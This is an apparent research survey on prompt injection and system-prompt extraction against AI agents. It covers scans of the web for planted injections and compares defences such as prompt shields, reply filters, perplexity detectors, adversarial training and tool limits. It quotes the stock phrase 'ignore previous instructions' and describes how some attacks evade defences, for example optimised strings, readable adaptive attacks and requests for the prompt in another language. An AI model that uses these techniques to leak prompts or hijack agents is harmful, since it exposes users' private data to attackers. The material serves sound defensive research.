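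Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises the Google and Forcepoint findings as a web slowly filling with traps for agents. The scans support the claim that growth is slow. They show that people are planting injections, but not that agents are making harmful tool calls as a result.

### What a search for phrases can miss

None of these reports describes an optimised string. The closest category in Unit 42's data is garbled text, which made up 1.8% of the techniques it recorded and consists of readable commands broken up with odd punctuation. One of Sewani's ten payloads contains a long run of random-looking characters, but he interprets it as an imitation of an internal Anthropic control code, and nothing suggests that a search algorithm produced it.

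This absence is weak evidence because of how the researchers searched. Sewani lists four triggers that led Forcepoint to the payloads, all readable phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Google also began with common phrases and warns that its method might miss unusual injections. Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 phrases, but a string of apparent gibberish would contain none of them.

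Even if such a string passed the first check, later checks would probably remove it, because a reviewer can't easily recognise an instruction in a string that looks meaningless. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model, and Google used Gemini and then people to judge what suspicious text was for.

Suppose the scanned pages contain $n$ optimised strings, and the scan catches each with probability $d$, independently of the others. The chance that it finds none is

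$$(1-d)^n$$

If $d$ is zero, the scan will find nothing, however many such strings there are. If $d$ is 1% and there are 100 strings, the scan will still miss all of them 37% of the time.

Some optimised attacks would be easier to find. The GCG injections on AgentDojo were partly plain English, so a scan could catch one if that part used a stock phrase, though it doesn't have to use one.

Khodayari and colleagues considered searching for optimised strings by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and tends to be high for such strings. They decided that running a model over more than a billion pages would cost too much. The search would also find plenty of harmless gibberish, such as product codes and compressed scripts. Even searches for readable phrases produce many false alarms, because articles about injection quote them. Only 43% of the matches in Common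 Crawl were real injections.

The scans also cover only some of the places where an attacker could put a string. Common Crawl leaves out private email and most social media, and a malicious website can show an AI agent a different page from the one it shows a crawler.

A better reason to think that optimised strings are rare on the public web is that they take a lot of computation to produce. Anybody can copy a known template, while a universal GCG search like the one by Hofer and colleagues takes most of a day on specialised hardware. Google similarly argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that injection in general has until now seemed difficult and unreliable. It expects this to change as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use AI to automate their work.

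Stock phrases already work poorly on closed models, so serious attackers will need something better, though not necessarily strings optimised token by token. The winning attacks in Gray Swan's competition were readable, and readable injections also did better than GCG strings on AgentDojo. Optimised strings make more sense where a person will see the text and mustn't understand it, as with the shared prompt that Fu and colleagues imagined a job-seeker pasting into a chat. Such an attack could take place entirely in private conversations, which none of these scans cover.

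## Tests of defences

A developer can try to stop an attack by rewording the system prompt, screening incoming text, training the model to ignore injected instructions, checking its replies, or limiting what its tools can do. Tests have to measure how useful the application remains as well as how many attacks fail, because an application could prevent all leaks by refusing every request.

### Rewording or replacing the system prompt

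Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, LeakBench, that measures both leakage and how well the application still does its job. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections and, for each of three open models, the 200 extraction queries from their attention experiment, including PLeak's. It also has about 5,000 harmless queries to test ordinary use. A language model scores leakage, the quality of ordinary answers, and how well those answers match the undefended application's behaviour, each from 1 to 10.

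Yang and colleagues compared three types of existing defence. Four of the defences add text to the system prompt, such as a decoy prompt or a long meaningless prefix. PromptKeeper runs a statistical test on each reply and suppresses any that seem to leak the prompt. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned vectors that produce similar behaviour, so the model has no prompt text to repeat.

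The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also includes a plain instruction to keep the prompt secret, and AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues developed.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Match with undefended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Four other additions to the prompt | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 | 6.59–7.03 |
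| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Extra text did little to stop leaks, which fits the survey finding that about half of the leaking applications already had a defensive instruction. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, with leakage of about 2.5, but made the application much less useful on all three. It assumes that normal replies have similar probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that replies from realistic applications vary too much for this assumption to hold, so PromptKeeper suppresses harmless replies.

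The learned replacements nearly eliminated leakage but lost part of the application's behaviour. They are trained on a limited set of example questions and answers, which can't cover every rule in a complicated prompt. AREA avoids this by keeping the readable prompt alongside its trained vectors. Its training also penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless queries.

Yang and colleagues report that AREA improves usability by over 33% compared with PromptObfuscation and SysVec, rather than with an unprotected application. On Llama-3.1, AREA's two usefulness scores average 7.00, which is 33% higher than PromptObfuscation's average of 5.25 but slightly lower than the plain instruction's 7.48. Yang and colleagues built the benchmark and ran the rival defences themselves, so an independent comparison might give a different margin.

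The experimenters also tested AREA against four types of readable query designed to get past it. These had averaged above 6 for leakage without the defence, but scored 1.00 to 1.34 with it. In a harsher test, a language model kept rewriting its queries, and the experimenters used the real system prompt to select the most successful ones. After 90 rounds, the replies' semantic similarity to the prompt had reached about 0.67, close to the 0.63 to 0.68 measured with the plain instruction in the main comparison. Most of these replies paraphrased the prompt rather than copying it. A real attacker couldn't select queries this way, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how much real attacks would leak.

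AREA is only available to whoever runs the model, because it inserts vectors directly into the model's input. A developer who uses a closed model through an API can only send text. *PSM*, a November 2025 paper on a method called Prompt Sensitivity Minimisation, is aimed at these developers. One language model proposes short passages, called shields, to add to the end of the system prompt, and a program gives each a score to minimise:

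$$\text{score}(S) = L(P \oplus S) + 100 \cdot \max(0,\; 0.9 - U(P \oplus S))$$

$P$ is the system prompt and $S$ the shield. $L$ measures leakage over 50 extraction queries, with most weight on the queries that leak the most. $U$ measures how close the application's answers stay to a set of reference answers, where 1 means as close as before. A shield that keeps 90% of this similarity has no penalty, but one that keeps 80% has a penalty of 10, which no reduction in leakage could offset. The next request for proposals includes the best shields so far and their scores.

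PSM's two developers tested it on three small closed models from OpenAI. With 30 application-style system prompts and handwritten queries from the Raccoon catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini revealed the prompt's meaning 59% of the time with no defence, 51% with a plain instruction and 5% with PSM. On GPT-5-mini the figures were 42%, 28% and 8%. Usefulness stayed between 99.7% and 115% of its original level. A score above 100% means the answers moved closer to GPT-4o's reference answers, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

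The leakage rates are averages over 59 queries, so an average of 8% could mean that anywhere from 8% to nearly all of the prompts leak in response to at least one query. The developers kept the test queries out of the search for shields, which makes the result more convincing. However, the queries were all readable and nobody adjusted them to get past the shield, so PSM might do worse against optimised strings.

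### Checking the reply

Software can also search each reply for the system prompt before the user receives it. The PSM tests included a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini with the application-style prompts, the filter reduced leakage from 59% to 3%, slightly better than PSM. But when the queries asked for the prompt in another language, the filter only reduced leakage from 59% to 48%, while PSM reduced it to 6%. PLeak exploits the same weakness by having the application alter its output.

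Filters have a better record with short secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that adapted its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Access keys are easier to filter than system prompts because an attacker needs the exact key, whereas even a paraphrased prompt is valuable to a competitor. A filter for keys still has to recognise encoded copies.

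Screening the user's queries is harder. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, an existing prompt-injection detector, on LeakBench, and it caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries. DataSentinel looks for text that takes over the model's task, but a request to repeat the text above can look like an ordinary question.

### Filtering unreadable strings

Optimised gibberish should be easier to detect than a polite question, because its perplexity is usually so high. For a text of $n$ tokens,

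$$\text{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter flags any text above a threshold.

A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole text can miss a short adversarial string inside it. Suppose an email has 380 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of one in 20, and an adversarial string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in 8,000. The perplexity of the whole email is 27, which is unremarkable. Windowed filters score a few tokens at a time, so a window containing just the string would have a perplexity of 8,000.

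*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests on emails containing injections. An attack called Beam Search produced the unreadable strings. A perplexity filter caught 75% of these strings on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no false alarms on the harmless emails in the test. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 68% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A 20-token window raised detection to 81% with no false alarms, or to about 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

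Even a low false-alarm rate causes problems when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 contains an adversarial string, a filter with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 100 harmless emails for every attack it catches. Code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter would flag far more than 1% of some users' harmless email. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that early work on perplexity filters found high false-alarm rates.

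An attacker can also avoid a perplexity filter by optimising for readable text. When Shi and colleagues applied a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate to attacks on Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of their three attack methods, TAP and Actor Critic, produce natural language, which doesn't cause the unusual rise in perplexity that the filter detects.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested perplexity filters on 1,012 jailbreak prompts from five optimisation methods, some of which explicitly reward readability. They also chose an equal number of harmless questions whose perplexity matched that of the readable attacks. This ensured that an ordinary perplexity filter could do no better than guess, but real traffic also includes harmless text with high perplexity,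 such as noisy or multilingual messages. Windowed filters still detected many of the attacks, because a readable suffix can contain a few improbable tokens.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose looking for a sustained change instead of a single spike. At each token they measure how uncertain the model is about the next one, and compare this with its typical uncertainty while reading the system prompt. If $Z_t$ is the standardised difference, the detector keeps a running total:

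$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

In ordinary text the differences mostly cancel out and the running total keeps returning to zero, but in an adversarial suffix they tend to be positive, so the total climbs until it crosses a threshold. The results for Llama-2-7B imply that this detector caught roughly 84% of the attacks and flagged 22% of the harmless prompts. The best windowed filter caught about as many attacks but flagged 42% of the harmless prompts. Applying the running total to token improbability worked even better than applying it to uncertainty, so the gain comes mainly from adding up evidence over many tokens.

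The detector's false-alarm rate of 22% is far too high for blocking messages automatically, although the harmless test prompts were deliberately difficult. Operators could instead use it to select messages for a slower, more accurate classifier. The detector's developers tested it on suffixes added to users' messages, not on strings inside emails or web pages. They also note that an attacker could try to keep the model's uncertainty steady.

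Other defences try to disrupt the string instead of detecting it. Unreadable suffixes are very sensitive to small changes. *Against The Achilles' Heel* reports that SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the input, reduced GCG's jailbreak success to below 1%. Paraphrasing an email before the agent reads it should have a similar effect, but it preserves the meaning of a readable injection. Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing only slightly reduced the success of attacks on Gemini 2.0.

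### Training the model against injection

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. Its researchers generated a wide range of simulated conversations and used automated attacks to find injections that worked in them. They then paired each injection with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's, and trained the model on these pairs.

Shi and colleagues tested the result by searching for new injections against Gemini 2.5. An attack succeeded if an email made the model call a function with the user's passport number. The training data included attacks that used the email function but none that used the calendar function.

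| Function | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP (readable) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic (readable) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search (unreadable) | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP (readable) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search (unreadable) | 98.6% | 0% |

Success fell most for the unreadable strings, even with the calendar function, which suggests that training can greatly reduce the risk from them. TAP's readable injections still nearly always worked with that function. The two models differ in other ways, and Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to manipulate in plain language. The attackers in their tests could use the model's outputs and estimated probabilities but not its weights, so a gradient-based search might find unreadable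 strings that still work.

Shi and colleagues report that training reduced attack success by an average of about 47 percentage points across the six rows of the table. They found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when it launched. They ran the attacks on the model without the product's other safeguards.

When Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the email telling the trained model not to reveal private information, TAP's success with the calendar function fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But the warning would also hinder a user who wanted to send their passport number to a hotel. The researchers think it probably works better in their simple test, which has a single unwanted call, than against more complex attacks.

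### Separating the user's request from outside text

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In Google DeepMind's version, the software inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. This typically adds only 100 to 200 tokens per request. Shi and colleagues found that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the injection, not by helping the model see where the outside text began and ended. They expect it to be weaker in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry a whole word's meaning.

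Another approach keeps outside text away from the model that judges the tool call. Shi and colleagues gave a second model only the user's request and the agent's proposed tool call, and asked it whether the call made sense. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, the second model can flag the call without reading the injection. This was the strongest external defence they tested, even against attacks tuned to it.

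Using a second model to check tool calls against the user's request fails when the attacker wants something similar to what the user asked for. If the user asks the agent to forward work emails, a call that forwards them to the attacker may look reasonable. An attacker can also try to insert instructions into the call's arguments, which the second model has to read. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the check would block legitimate calls.

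### Why fixed tests overrate a defence

A test with fixed strings uses attacks that somebody has already found, usually on an undefended model. Let $A_D(s)$ be the success rate of string $s$ against an application with defence $D$, and let $s_0$ be the best string against the undefended version. The fixed test measures $A_D(s_0)$, but an attacker who can search against the defence is looking for the best string there:

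$$\max_s A_D(s) \;\geq\; A_D(s_0)$$

The gap can be especially large for optimised strings because they depend on an exact sequence of tokens. A defence may disrupt them just by changing the surrounding text, without making the model less likely to follow injected instructions. The attacker can then repeat the search with the defence in place.

Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. New searches against Gemini 2.5 then reached 94.6% with the calendar function. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 18%, because the 1,799 prompts covered other tools and more kinds of private data, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set of prompts alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

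*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have broken many published defences, including 12 in one study and all eight in another.

The same caution applies to defensive instructions in system prompts. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, every extraction attack became much less effective once the researchers added such an instruction. They expected this because they hadn't designed any of the attacks to get past a defence.

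Adaptive tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the search is poor. Shi and colleagues compared new and reused injections for 24 combinations of attack and defence, and the reused ones succeeded more often in eight of them. They suspect that some defences make the feedback too noisy for the search to improve, even though effective injections exist. A tester should therefore try both and report the higher success rate. Even then, a low rate shows only that a particular attacker failed within a particular budget.

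### Limits outside the model

Restrictions on tools don't depend on how the model responds to a string, because ordinary software decides which calls to execute. Suppose the software only executes calls from an allowed set $K$, and $h(a)$ is the harm that call $a$ would do. Then for every possible string,

$$\text{harm per executed call} \;\leq\; \max_{a \in K} h(a)$$

The limit doesn't depend on the string, so a better search algorithm can't raise it. This holds only if the attacker can't change the rules or find a bug in the software that enforces them. Harm can also add up over many calls, so the software may need to cap their number or total cost.

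Restricted permissions make $K$ smaller. If an agent can read a mailbox but has no tool that sends anything out, an injected string can make its summary wrong but can't make it email the contents to a stranger. If a shopping agent has a total budget of $200, an attacker can't make it spend $2,000. However, users then have to send replies and make larger purchases themselves. The developer can reduce this extra work by matching permissions to the request, for example by providing the email tool only when the user has asked to send something.

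Blocking external addresses, as Mistral did for images in LeChat, closes one of the main routes for stolen data but also keeps out legitimate content. A list of approved websites is less restrictive, but it helps only if an attacker can't read data sent to those sites. Some routes, such as the shared calendar in the Gemini attack, don't need an external address.

User confirmation lets an application keep powerful tools, because the software waits for approval before executing a risky call. The user has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the agent repeats the attacker's false information, as in Choi and colleagues' attacks. The software should therefore show the actual recipient, amount or command from the call, not just the agent's description. Each request also interrupts the user, and someone who approves dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

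These limits cannot remove a dangerous action that the application needs for its job. An assistant that emails new customers must be able to write to addresses it has never seen, and one of those could belong to an attacker. In such cases the developer still needs a model that resists injection, so that the permitted action is less likely to be misused. Shi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, and point to CaMeL, a design that treats the model as an untrusted component.
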